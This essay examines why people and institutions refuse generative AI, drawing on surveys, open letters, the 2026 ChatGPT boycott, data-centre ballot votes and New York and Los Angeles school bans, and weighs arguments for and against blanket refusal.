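| Environmental cost | Partly | How much energy each use takes, and how use affects construction |
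| Protecting a skill | Partly | What using a model does to learning |
| Solidarity with workers | Hardly | What the workers themselves want |
| Distrust of output | Yes | How current models do on the task in question |
| Keeping "no" available to others | Hardly | What institutions do when few people opt out |

In the Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 newsletter post *Friends Don't Let Friends Prompt*, Bender describes trying most of these reasons in conversations at a science-fiction convention. One fan, who ran role-playing games, used an image generator to make pictures of the characters, sold none of them and would not have hired an artist. Bender brought up stolen art, the data workers who look at horrific output so that users don't have to, and the environmental damage. Only her further point, that every use helps justify training the next model and building the next data centre, persuaded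 the fan.

The strength of that argument depends on how companies respond to use, not on how good the pictures are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company builds a data centre each time daily requests grow by a billion. Almost every extra request changes nothing, but one in a billion triggers a new data centre, so on average each request accounts for a billionth of one. That is tiny, but it is as much as each request would account for if the data centre were divided equally among all billion. If the company instead builds according to what investors expect, one person's requests probably matter even less.

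People sometimes add a belief about capability to a reason for refusal that would hold without it. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, quote a scientist who thought the environmental and social harms weren't worth the small amount of time the tools would save. If the tools would save a lot of time, the scientist would have to reconsider. Another respondent called the training of AI "basically theft", an objection that doesn't depend on how much time the tools save.

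When people refuse to use AI in order to protect a skill, the effect on the user matters most. Bender argues that people who have ChatGPT polish their work emails miss the chance to learn to write them, or to turn to a colleague for help. O'Brien and colleagues cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers, who found that a conversational assistant impaired programmers' understanding of code and their ability to debug it, without making them significantly faster on average. A student can act on that finding without following every new release. But whether the skill will still be worth having in ten years depends a good deal on what models can do by then.

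Solidarity with workers doesn't always require giving up AI entirely. If workers ask the public to stop using a product, their supporters have a reason to stop. But Hollywood's film workers went on strike in 2023 partly over how studios could use AI, and people can support a demand like that and still use ChatGPT at home.

Of the reasons for refusing AI, distrust of its output depends most on what the models can do, so it goes out of date soonest. Fortune's *Why are workers resisting AI* (2026) describes a lawyer named Bloch who tried AI for legal research, including tools built for lawyers, and found that it made things up. She had tested the task she cared about, which many enthusiasts have not done for the professions they expect AI to transform. She would still need to repeat the test from time to time.

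Despite her post's title, Bender says her goal is "making 'no' a viable option" rather than a full ban. She declines face scans at American airports every time, partly to keep up the habit and partly to make declining easier for others. If nearly everyone accepted the scan, officers might find refusal suspicious, and the agency running the scans would have less reason to maintain an alternative. A person can value that alternative for others while believing that the scanner works perfectly.

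Bender also compares AI with plastic, which is now so common that avoiding it takes Americans a lot of time and money. She thinks refusing AI has more effect now, before it becomes as hard to avoid. She may be right, and Fortune reports a Gallup finding that about half of US employees still use AI once a year or not at all. But plastic spread largely because it was useful, so how long AI stays easy to refuse will depend partly on how well the models work, even if the wish to keep that choice open doesn't depend on their performance.

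### Refusal in schools and universities

Educators have made some of the most organised attempts to keep that choice open. In *Refusing Educational Technology*, Shah, Stroupe and colleagues (2026) argue for caution and a readiness to refuse. Between them they hold degrees in computer science, engineering and other technical fields, and they study how generative AI affects teaching, so their position is hard to attribute to ignorance.

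They begin with the record of earlier technologies. In 1913 Thomas Edison claimed that silent films would soon replace books in schools, and in 1984 the computer scientist Seymour Papert predicted that the computer would "blow up the school". In 2012 struggling mathematics students who were given online courses to help them passed at a lower rate than a control group. Shah and colleagues add that software for monitoring pupils has revealed some pupils' sexual orientation without their permission and brought others into contact with the police.

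They mainly criticize what they call critical optimism, the belief that AI does serious harm but can do good with the right safeguards. They quote a university syllabus that accuses technology companies of the "outright theft of labor" and then encourages students to use the models anyway, because doing so may help them produce better work in less time. They ask what the criticism was for if it could never lead anyone to refuse to use the models.

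Shah and colleagues reject a universal "no". By refusal they mean blocking a technology where people can reasonably expect it to do more harm than good. They describe three forms:

- **Curricular refusal:** teachers show pupils that not using a tool is a legitimate choice.
- **Bureaucratic refusal:** teachers sidestep an order from above. One teacher, told to attend training sponsored by an AI company, joined colleagues and researchers to investigate whether the product had any value for their teaching.
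- **Administrative refusal:** school leaders hold back, for example by running a small pilot before signing a long contract.

This position accepts premises 1 and 2, since people can't expect a tool to do more harm than good without some idea of what it does. It also keeps people in contact with the tool, because a pilot tests it. Calling a pilot "refusal" makes the proposal sound more radical than it is. The historical record is a good reason to distrust sales talk, but the failure of school films is weak evidence about a system that can answer a pupil's questions. Shah and colleagues also point to medicine, where new drugs go through years of vetting. That comparison supports careful trials, which need people willing to take the drug.

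Their most useful suggestion is that people inclined to refuse ask what evidence would convince them that refusal was no longer the best option. This is a better way to act under uncertainty than Bjarnason's advice to wait until the investment bubble bursts, because a fall in share prices would be poor evidence of whether the models help anyone teach or write code.

The signatories of *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025) go further. Their reasons include exploited labour, the piracy of artists' work, misinformation, carbon emissions and harm to students' mental health. They also say that there is insufficient evidence that students learn more by using generative AI. The letter, dated 6 July 2025, has 1,376 signatures and contains eight pledges, here in shortened form:

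1. Not to mark work, give feedback or design courses with generative AI.
2. Not to promote products built on "unethically-developed" models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.
3. Not to accept sales claims without evidence.
4. Not to train students to replace their own intellectual effort with AI.
5. Not to ask students or staff to go against academic integrity by promoting unethical products.
6. Not to rewrite the curriculum to insert generative AI for the sake of "AI literacy".
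7. Not to force educators to comply with technology they find unethical.
8. To honour students' right to refuse as well.

In *The Right to Resist*, Leon Furze defends the signatories, although he did not sign the letter, uses AI and trains others to use it. He points out that the letter doesn't call for a ban, because signatories are choosing for themselves and not for their colleagues. He also notes that some of the letter's critics had not read it, and that a few appeared to have relied on ChatGPT summaries.

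Furze is right that using AI doesn't commit anyone to making others use it. But the pledges aren't purely personal, since a teacher who leaves AI out of a course makes that choice for the students too. Furze answers the charge that these students will fall behind by saying that he has never met a teacher who set out to harm students, and that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg did well without AI lessons. However, teachers can harm students without meaning to, and Musk and Zuckerberg weren't behind their peers, because nobody had AI lessons when they were at school.

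He has a better argument when he asks for evidence that a literature student who does without AI will be worse off five or ten years later. He also wrote that there was no direct evidence that generative AI improves learning. Shah and colleagues claim, more carefully, that research has found no *consistent* evidence of a benefit.

In March 2026, American college writing teachers described refusal as a right. According to CCCC's *2026 Resolutions* (2026), members of the Conference on College Composition and Communication affirmed that students and teachers have a right not to use generative AI in writing classes, or even to open an account. They appealed to academic freedom and cited Benjamin, among other scholars of refusal. They also recommended that teachers who use AI offer assignments without it, and never put a student's work into a model without consent. (The conference's parent body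 later voted to withdraw its charter, according to an update from CCCC (2026), so the resolution may carry less weight in future.)

The resolution includes a warning that teachers' refusal "should not be read as evidence of being uninformed". That is fair, but refusal isn't evidence of being well informed either. A right to refuse doesn't depend on being well informed, since a patient may turn down an operation for a silly reason.

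In *The Trouble with Refusal Rights* (AI in Society, 2026), a critic of the resolution argues that choosing classroom tools is ordinary professional judgement and needs no special right. Academic freedom protects a teacher who assigns ChatGPT as much as one who refuses it, and a faculty's collective decisions about the curriculum override one member's preferences. The critic also doubts that anyone is forcing writing teachers to use AI. In a 2025 survey by the American Association of University Professors, 15% of faculty said their institution mandated AI use, but 81% had to use learning platforms with built-in AI features. The critic thinks these platforms explain most of the "mandates".

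The point about collective decisions is a good one, and Benjamin's account of the San supports it, because the councils complained that researchers had dealt only with individuals. The critic is less convincing about students. A teacher who requires ChatGPT also awards the grade, so a student who objects has much less power than a teacher who objects to a dean. (*When a blanket rule makes sense for an institution* discusses rules that bind everyone.)

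### Why non-users stay away

Open letters attract people with strong reasons for refusal. Surveys give a better idea of why other people don't use the models, and many of their reasons are ordinary. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a study of Italy, separates 151 non-users who had not heard of chatbots or could not use them from 222 who preferred not to use them or saw no point. *Digital self-Efficacy as a foundation for a generative AI usage framework* (2026) similarly distinguishes university teachers who were cautiously waiting because they lacked time or training from those who had decided against the tools. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), 38 respondents who didn't use generative AI most often mentioned a lack of skill or time, followed by having no need for it.

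Ethical objections are common too. Gallup surveyed 23,717 American employees in February 2026. Among those who did not use AI even though their employers made it available, 46% preferred to keep working as they did, 43% were ethically opposed to AI, and 43% worried about privacy, security or compliance.

O'Brien and colleagues surveyed 868 scientists who program, mostly at American universities, in July and August 2025. Those who had never tried generative AI for programming, or had tried it and stopped using it, wrote 210 explanations in their own words, some of which gave several reasons.

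| Reason | Explanations that mention it |
|---|---|
| Wanting to develop or keep their own skills | 45 |
| Ethical concerns | 45 |
| No need for it | 42 |
| It saves no time | 41 |
| It is inaccurate or unreliable | 40 |
| Existing tools are enough | 21 |
| Unfamiliar with the tools | 19 |

The scientists were volunteers, so the exact numbers may not hold for scientists in general. Still, the complaints about time and accuracy depend directly on what the models can do, while most of the ethical ones do not. Describing a better model to these people therefore answers only some of them.

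The same survey gives reason to doubt that users know what current models can do. Of 609 scientists who named their main tool, 391 said ChatGPT and only 17 said Claude Code or Cursor. Most users had therefore spent little or no time with the agents that enthusiasts were urging sceptics to try. Those who accepted more lines of code at once also tended to feel more productive. O'Brien and colleagues think scientists may judge their productivity by how much code they generate rather than by whether they have checked it.

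Visual artists refuse far more often. Of the 378 professionals whom Jiang and colleagues surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026, 85% never used generative AI in their work, and 99% disliked it. The researchers recruited most of them through artists' social media networks for a survey about AI's effects on their workplaces, and acknowledge that this may have attracted people with strong negative views. Some artists also had commercial reasons to abstain. A scientific illustrator said art directors immediately blacklist anyone they catch using AI.

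Almost half of these artists saw AI-generated images in their practice every day, and some had to work from generated images that clients sent them. An illustrator who receives such images each week can judge their quality without ever typing a prompt, though she may learn little about how much effort they took or what a language model can do. So premise 4 is false for her if contact includes seeing the output.

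Other artists had used the models and stopped. One tried Midjourney, an image generator, during early testing and quit after learning that its makers had used artists' work without permission. Another quit because the tools consistently failed to produce usable results. Newer image generators give the second artist a reason to look again, either by trying one or by studying what other people have made with it. The first artist has no such reason unless the makers have started asking permission.

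## The case against blanket refusal, and the replies

Opponents of blanket refusal say that refusers give up their say over the rules, damage their own credibility, go without real benefits and change nothing. These arguments apply somewhat differently to a political movement than to a person, because its members can divide the work. A union can ask its members not to use language models and still pay two members to test what the models do.

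### Influence over the rules

Governments will write rules for AI whether or not its opponents take part, so opponents who stay away will have to live with other people's rules. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism* makes this argument to the left by comparing the present to the drafting of a constitution by unelected capitalists.

In February 2026, Dan Kagan-Kans made a broader case in *The left is missing out on AI*, published in Transformer. He claims that the American left, as a movement, has refused to engage seriously with AI and has ceded the debate to the right. He quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who argued that whoever reaches a big problem first gets to set the rules for discussing it. Much of his evidence comes from magazines such as *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, which had all described chatbots as machines that predict, rearrange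 or process words. He thinks the left treats such descriptions as settling what AI can do, now and in the future. He traces the idea to Bender and says most people who repeat it mistake her philosophical claim about meaning for a scientific measurement of ability.

He compares this to climate denial. Carbon dioxide warms the planet even though it makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, because its molecules absorb infrared radiation that nitrogen and oxygen cannot. He argues that people in both debates take a description of a mechanism as proof that its effects must be small.

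The comparison identifies a real mistake in reasoning, but it is unfair in two ways. Nearly all climate scientists agree that carbon dioxide is warming the planet, whereas AI researchers still disagreed in early 2026 about how far language models could go. People who deny climate change also tend to oppose regulation, while many critics of AI want more of it. Kagan-Kans gives a better example of the damage this mistake can do. In the autumn of 2025, *n+1* predicted that AI's improvement would stall and its bubble would burst. Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out within weeks. Readers who believed the prediction had little reason to work on rules for a technology they expected to go away.

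Kagan-Kans mostly attacks people who dismiss AI, though, and they are not always the people who refuse to use it. Someone who won't open ChatGPT because they think it is dangerously powerful is taking it seriously. Kagan-Kans also exempts many politicians on the left, including Bernie Sanders, who had been warning about AI's dangers.

Three critics of the industry answered him. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who wrote a sympathetic history of the Luddites, argued in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate* that left-liberal criticism had already done much to shape public opinion. He pointed to polls in which Americans were more worried than enthusiastic about AI, to successful campaigns against data centres, to support for state laws in New York, Colorado and California, and to the 2023 Hollywood strikes.

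In Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, Gita Jackson rejected the idea that the left is hostile to technology. The leftists Jackson knows love high-speed rail and mRNA vaccines. They ask who benefits from any technology, and Jackson thinks AI mainly benefits the people who make money from it. Jackson thinks the real division is between businesses, which have adopted AI, and workers, who have not.

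The third, Catherine Bracy, mostly sided with Kagan-Kans, although her organisation, TechEquity, leads more than 40 left-leaning groups that campaign for AI rules in California. In *The Critics are Right*, she agrees with Merchant that the left is not losing as badly as people say, but attributes much of this to the AI industry's poor behaviour. She complains that the left talks about corporate power and "algorithmic bias" while the right talks about children, relationships and what it means to be human. She thinks a movement that concedes that AI is unimportant cannot offer people a vision of life with it.

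Bracy also says that it hardly matters politically whether AI will be as transformative as its makers claim, because it is already reshaping society. That is true of a campaign against something that has already happened, such as a rise in electricity bills, but less true of rules for models that do not exist yet, since legislators have to decide which dangers are likely enough to justify the cost of preventing them.

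### What AI's critics won in 2026

Merchant's case looks strongest on data centres. Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many projects as in all of 2025, according to figures in Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*. In November, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Williams (2026), *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*. That count may include the ten Ohio cities and villages described in Ruddock (2026), *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, which voted to restrict large data centres in their charters, some by more than 70%. In Georgia, where data centres' effect on electricity bills had become an election issue, Democrats won control of the commission that regulates utilities for the first time since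 1996.

The left deserves only part of the credit for this backlash. *The year tech started losing* (Weigel, 2026) describes it as bipartisan, and *US liberal and conservative voters hate AI and data centers*, a forum comment comparing several polls, finds Democrats only about 10 to 20 points more opposed than Republicans. But left-leaning groups did much of the early work. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) links the results to a years-long fight by Black environmental organisers.

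The record on legislation is more mixed. Alex Bores wrote the RAISE Act, a New York AI law, and ran for Congress on a platform that emphasised AI regulation. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reports that he released an eight-point plan for federal rules. He lost his primary in June. The two main networks of AI super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, had put $21.3 million into supporting or opposing him, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept.

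The industry did worse in November, when most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). These losses are weaker evidence of the industry's decline than they seem, because The Intercept found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

Merchant's evidence is weakest on labour. His main example, the screenwriters' strike, is three years old, and public sympathy for the strikers has not stopped employers elsewhere from cutting jobs. In Davenport and Srinivasan's survey, 60% of executives said they had already cut staff in anticipation of AI.

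The data centre votes refute the claim that a movement whose writers call AI "autocomplete" must lose its influence. But the votes were about electricity bills, land and local control, and people could have a sound opinion on those without knowing what GPT-6 could do. A town can block a building without deciding how a company should test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before releasing it. So Kagan-Kans may still be right about the rules that depend most on what models can do.

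The votes also provide little evidence about refusal itself. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users in 2026, so many people who voted against a data centre had probably used it. Organising and winning do not seem to have required them either to give it up or to keep using it.

### Telling people that a tool they like is useless

Critics who call AI useless are often talking to people who use it. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) describes a survey of 2,060 American federal policymakers and senior staff, in which six in ten said they used AI at least once a day. A staff member who has used a chatbot to summarise a bill, and thought the summary was good, will probably discount a campaigner who says chatbots can't do that. They may then discount the campaigner's claims about surveillance too.

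A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this loss of trust could be. Suppose the staff member thinks there is an 80% chance that the campaigner is reliable. A reliable campaigner would call this tool useless 5% of the time, and an unreliable one would do so 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the campaigner is reliable falls to:

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 29%

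Anil Dash, a technologist and blogger, made a related complaint in September 2025, quoted in Willison (2025). He agreed with the substance of almost every common criticism of AI, but said that critics were competing to be the most scathing and that this had "done zero to slow down adoption". He acknowledged that much of the adoption came from companies bundling AI into other products, but said that people were also choosing to download the apps, which topped the app stores nearly every day.

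Dash can't know that the effect was zero, since nobody knows how many people would have used AI if critics had been kinder or said nothing. Criticism can also change what people think without changing what they use. The sociologist Mark Carrigan points out in *What is AI criticism for?* that many people can explain how social media manipulates them and still keep posting. Voters who dislike data centres but use ChatGPT may be doing the same.

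The best reply is that this argument counts against a false claim but not against refusal. A critic can say "this probably saves you time, and I still won't use it". Merchant says nearly that in Bateman and Merchant (2026), *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, a podcast interview in which he declines to say that AI is not useful and accepts that it can write code. Jackson is more vulnerable to the argument, having written that AI has so far improved life only for those who stand to get rich from it. Many readers will be able to think of an exception, perhaps themselves.

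Critics also don't have to accept everything that users say. The programmers in METR's first trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Critics can use this evidence to argue that users may be saving less time than they think, without denying the good answers users remember getting.

More practice with the models would not necessarily stop critics from exaggerating. May suggested that academics and artists argue badly about AI because it threatens their livelihoods, and a historian who commented on Kagan-Kans's essay offers some support for this. The historian often hears colleagues say that ChatGPT gets everything wrong, and considers this "just cope" in response to what ChatGPT has done to teaching. In the historian's view, their real worry is that students get the tool before they have learned to do the work themselves. Admitting that the tool works would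 strengthen that complaint, since a chatbot that couldn't write a passable essay would hardly threaten the college essay.

### Benefits to the refuser and the cause

A person who refuses a useful tool loses whatever it would have given them. If they alone lose out, other people have little reason to complain. There is more reason to object when a political movement refuses, because its supporters and the people it hopes to help may lose out as well.

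Matt Bruenig, who founded the left-wing People's Policy Project, worried in an email to Kagan-Kans that the left might abstain from AI in campaigns and policy work while the right did not. Kagan-Kans supported this with figures the American Association of Political Consultants collected in spring 2025, which showed that 44% of Republican political consultants used AI daily for work, compared with 28% of Democratic ones. A month after his essay appeared, the association published new figures in *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026).

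| Consultants who use AI daily for work | Spring 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 44% | 64% |
| Democrats | 28% | 49% |
| Gap | 16 points | 15 points |

By March 2026, Democratic consultants were using AI more than Republican ones had been when the association collected Kagan-Kans's figures. The gap between the parties had barely closed, but the survey is too small to measure it precisely. It covered 213 people, about 96 from each party, so the margin of error on the 15-point gap is roughly 14 points. The figures also measure only daily use, so a consultant who opens ChatGPT twice a week counts among the 51% of Democrats who do not use AI daily. The figures are evidence that Democrats were slower to adopt AI, but only weak evidence that they were refusing it.

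How the two parties use AI may matter more than how often. Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* reports that 61% of Republican campaign professionals used AI to make images, video or audio, compared with 25% of Democrats, while Democrats were more likely to have formal rules for staff. These figures seem to come from a survey of only 68 people, described in Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI*. In that survey, 74% said that within an election cycle or two, AI would be essential for competing.

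That was a forecast, and nobody has shown that AI wins elections. Democrats did well in many of the contests of November 2026 even though their consultants used it less. Elections depend on too many other things for this to prove that AI made no difference, but it is hard to argue that going slowly did the party much harm. METR's trial gives reason to doubt self-reports like the consultants' claim that AI improves their work. The consultants most often valued it for drafting internal documents and summarising text, which may save a campaign some money without changing many votes.

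Using a tool can also damage a cause. If a screenwriters' union had ChatGPT write its leaflets, the studios could easily cite them against its demands. A housing charity that used ChatGPT to summarise planning documents would run much less risk, because its case doesn't depend on how people feel about AI. So whether a movement should give up these benefits depends partly on what it is fighting for.

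Some refusers fear that activists who come to rely on the tools will stop wanting to regulate them. The consultant survey is mildly reassuring. The share of consultants using AI daily rose from 34% to 57% in a year, yet about two-thirds of all consultants wanted more government regulation of AI in campaigns both times. Daily users were much more positive than other consultants about AI's effect on politics, though the survey can't show whether using AI made them optimistic or optimists were more inclined to use it.

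### Whether one person's refusal changes anything

One argument against blanket refusal is that it is futile. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, and OpenAI will not notice if one of them leaves.

1. A harm gives a person reason to avoid an act only if the act makes a difference to the harm.
2. One person's use of a language model makes no difference to the harms that AI companies do.
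3. So those harms give nobody a reason to stop using language models.

But all 900 million users can say this, and together they are why the company exists. The philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated the problem in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. A thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. The victims end up in agony, though no torturer has made any of them noticeably worse off. Almost everyone thinks the torturers act wrongly, so something must be wrong with the argument.

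One way out is to deny step 2. A single act usually changes nothing but occasionally tips the balance, as with the request that triggers a new data centre. The same reasoning applies to boycotts:

Expected benefit of joining = chance that one more person tips the balance × benefit if the company gives in

Suppose a company will drop a harmful contract after two million cancellations, and a customer thinks any total between one and three million is equally likely. The customer then has a one in two million chance of casting the deciding cancellation. If dropping the contract would be worth $40 million to the people it harms, joining the boycott is worth $20 to them on average, which may well outweigh the trouble of switching to another chatbot. But if the customer is sure the total will fall far short, the chance is practically zero, and step 2 is true after all.

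Parfit denied step 1. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. This principle fits the many refusers who object to complicity and never expected OpenAI to notice them. However, it is hard to say where such complicity ends, since nearly everyone with a job, a bank account or a phone belongs to some set of people who together do harm. The principle explains why using a model might be wrong, but not how much a person must give up to avoid complicity.

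Refusers can also influence each other. If each refuser persuades r more people on average, and each of those persuades r more, one refusal eventually produces this many refusers:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r), if r is less than 1

One refusal becomes two when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. Refusing in silence persuades nobody, and refusing with contempt may put off people who were thinking of joining, which is roughly what Dash feared.

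Carrigan doubts that this kind of influence amounts to much. He thinks little would have changed, even inside universities, if every academic had decided when language models arrived that they were illegitimate and should be avoided on ethical grounds. Students did not wait for their lecturers' approval, and free online services spread through friends and advertising. He accepts that the technology would have failed if everyone had rejected it, but compares this to saying that capitalism would end if nobody believed in it.

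Carrigan says at the start that he is no longer sure he stands by the argument, and he had Claude rewrite the post lightly for clarity. The argument is a thought experiment, so it cannot show what would have happened. It is convincing about students' private use, but academics also set assignments, run examinations and advise on what universities buy, so a unanimous faculty could have done more than disapprove. (*When a blanket rule makes sense for an institution* covers institutional rules.) Carrigan wants critics to help people decide how to live with the models, which can include avoiding them entirely.

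He says he often hears the objection that treating the spread of AI as inevitable helps to make it so. The data centre votes give that objection some support, because many projects did not go ahead even though their developers had presumably expected to build them. But a ballot has advantages that one person's decision to stop using ChatGPT does not. It has a date and a known threshold, and it binds people who voted the other way.

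### The ChatGPT boycott of 2026

A campaign called QuitGPT was already urging people to leave ChatGPT when the backlash against OpenAI intensified at the end of February 2026. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI had replaced Anthropic on a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million after Anthropic fell out with the Department of Defense. Several figures then circulated that measured quite different things.

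| Measure | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app, 28 February | up 295% on the day before | how many people left |
| US downloads of ChatGPT, 28 February and 1 March | down 13%, then a further 5% | people who already had the app |
| US downloads of Claude, 27 and 28 February | up 37%, then 51% | how many of them gave up ChatGPT |
| QuitGPT's own count | over 2.5 million | how many of them did more than share the news |
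| Users whom ChatGPT reportedly lost | 1.5 million | how many of them had been paying |

The first figure is from Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* (2026), and Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) gives the firm's download data. Sensor Tower's figures are the most reliable of the five, because the firm tracks apps and had no part in the campaign. Uninstalls normally rose by an average of 9% a day, so that Saturday was clearly unusual.

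Fox 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that QuitGPT's total of 2.5 million included people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or posted about the boycott. Bhargava's *The Wildly Effective #QuitGPT Movement May be the Easiest Boycott* nonetheless treats all of them as people who had deleted ChatGPT and switched. Dazed mentions a reported loss of 1.5 million users, which would be about 0.17% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

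Even if all 1.5 million had been paying, OpenAI might have had trouble telling them apart from the subscribers it usually loses. *Harvard Study* (Faisal, 2026) reports a study of American card payments in which only 20% to 45% of subscribers to the four main AI providers were still paying after a year. Dazed puts ChatGPT's paying subscribers at 50 million. If 55% of them left each year, OpenAI would lose more than two million a month. This estimate is rough, because the card data are American and long-standing subscribers may be more loyal than new ones.

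The same study found that Anthropic's share of buyers tripled between January and April 2026. The boycott may have helped, but Anthropic had also released a new model, Claude 4.6. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that paying customers often switch anyway. No one has separated the effect of the boycott from that of the new model.

Live in the Future quotes the sociologist Dana Fisher, who says that cancelled subscriptions rarely sway a company unless they reach a critical mass. It then declares that QuitGPT had reached it. The figures don't support that. They show that a boycott can move customers within days and send a rival to the top of the App Store, but they don't show that QuitGPT cost OpenAI much money or changed what the company did for the Pentagon.

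The QuitGPT boycott had an advantage over blanket refusal because people who left ChatGPT could use another model. MediaPost's *QuitGPT is a real protest* notes that boycotts do best when consumers have alternatives, and its writer moved to Claude. A person who gives up every language model must do the work another way or leave it undone. Switching serves the aims of someone who objects to military contracts, but it fails someone who objects to AI, because it gives another AI company more money.

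### Selective refusal

People who left ChatGPT for Claude were refusing a supplier. Others refuse particular uses, as a teacher does who lets a model caption videos but not mark essays. Selective refusal avoids much of the case against blanket refusal, because selective refusers keep some of the benefits of the models and some contact with them, and are harder to dismiss as critics who have never tried them.

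Selective refusal is more demanding than a blanket rule, however, because the refusal has to match the reason behind it. Moving from ChatGPT to Claude makes sense as a protest against OpenAI's Pentagon contract, but it does little for someone who objects to how companies gathered their training data. The educators who signed the 2025 open letter named ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as unethically developed. The Democratic National Committee bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allows Gemini, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). An official explained that Gemini works well with the committee's existing tools. That is a sensible reason for an office to choose a product, but it would not satisfy someone with an ethical objection to all three.

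Selective refusers must also keep up to date. Companies sign new contracts and change their policies, and people who refuse only unreliable uses have to check from time to time which uses those are. Personal experience helps only with the uses they accept, so a teacher who knows how well a model writes captions may not know what an agent can do with a codebase.

Exceptions also tend to multiply. Shah and colleagues complained about critics who list the harms of AI and then always find a reason to use it. A person can guard against this by writing down in advance which uses they will decline and what would change their mind, and by checking every few months that they have actually turned some uses down. Some people will find this more trouble than it is worth and prefer to give up the models altogether, much as some drinkers find it easier to stop than to cut down.

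## When a blanket rule makes sense for an institution

A person deciding when to use a language model only has to judge their own cases. A school district or a software project has to judge other people's cases, often without being able to see what they did. So it may make sense for an institution to forbid every use, even when its leaders know that some uses are good. Examination boards, for example, ban phones from the exam hall because invigilators can't watch every screen, even though some candidates only want to check the time.

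### The condition

A ban is better than judging each case if:

H + J > V

H is the harm that a ban would prevent but case-by-case judgment would not. J is the extra cost of judging cases individually instead of enforcing a ban. V is the value of the good uses that the ban blocks. H is large when violations are hard to detect or bad uses outnumber good ones, and J is large when each case takes a lot of staff time.

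Suppose, with invented numbers, that pupils at a school want to use a model 100 times in a term. Forty of the uses would help them learn, with a benefit of 10 units each. The other 60 would do their work for them, with a harm of 8 units each. Judging each request takes effort equivalent to 3 units, and teachers miss 20 of the 60 bad uses. The benefit of the good uses (V) is then 400, the effort of judging all the requests (J) is 300, and the harm from the missed bad uses (H) is 160. J and H add up to 460, which is more than V, so the school should ban the model. The first row of the table shows these totals, and the other rows change the assumptions.

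| Situation | Allow everything | Judge each case | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | −80 | −60 | 0 |
| Early model, but pupils break the ban at home | −80 | −60 | −120 |
| Better model | +460 | +320 | 0 |
| Better model that also writes convincing essays | −200 | −500 | 0 |

In the second row, 15 of the bad uses continue at home despite the ban. The ban still blocks all the good uses, because the pupils who wanted to learn obey it. This makes it the worst choice. In the third row, a better model makes 70 of the uses good, and teachers miss only 10 of the 30 bad ones. The ban is now far from the best choice, and judging cases isn't worth the teachers' time either.

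The last row shows that better models can also strengthen the case for a ban. Here the model writes whole essays that no teacher can tell from a pupil's own, and each bad use counts as a loss of 30 because the pupil skips the entire exercise. But teachers can't enforce a ban by reading the essays, so it helps only if the school controls access to the model, for example by blocking it on school laptops and having pupils write in class.

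So whoever sets the rule needs to have a rough idea of what the models can do, and to check again when the models change. A complete ban makes checking harder, because an institution where nobody uses a model collects no evidence of its own about V.

### New York and Los Angeles

The two largest school districts in the United States both announced restrictions on pupils' use of generative AI on 2 September 2026.

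| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils covered | nearly 600,000, from classes for two-year-olds to eighth grade | all of them, about 378,000 |
| What they may not use | software in which pupils interact with generative AI | generative AI on the district's devices |
| Length | one school year | one school year |
| Recommendations due | April 2027 | by the end of the school year |

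New York's rule has exceptions for pupils with disabilities and those learning English. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), up to 50,000 high school pupils can take part in trials of five AI tools, including one that coaches them through mathematics problems. Every high school pupil also gets two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works and its risks. Teachers in both cities may still use AI, though New York City Public Schools forbids using it for grading.

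Both districts had planned or tried to separate good uses from bad. In March 2026, New York proposed a traffic-light system that gave most pupil use a yellow light, which left the decision to teachers. Critics called it vague, as Gould reports in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade* (2026), and thousands of parents petitioned for a moratorium. In Los Angeles, pupils aged 13 or over could use approved tools after taking a digital citizenship course and reviewing the district's rules, a spokesperson told K-12 Dive. Both districts had also blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, but by the following August New York had reversed course and Los Angeles was considering doing the same, as Mills Rodrigo recounts in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026).

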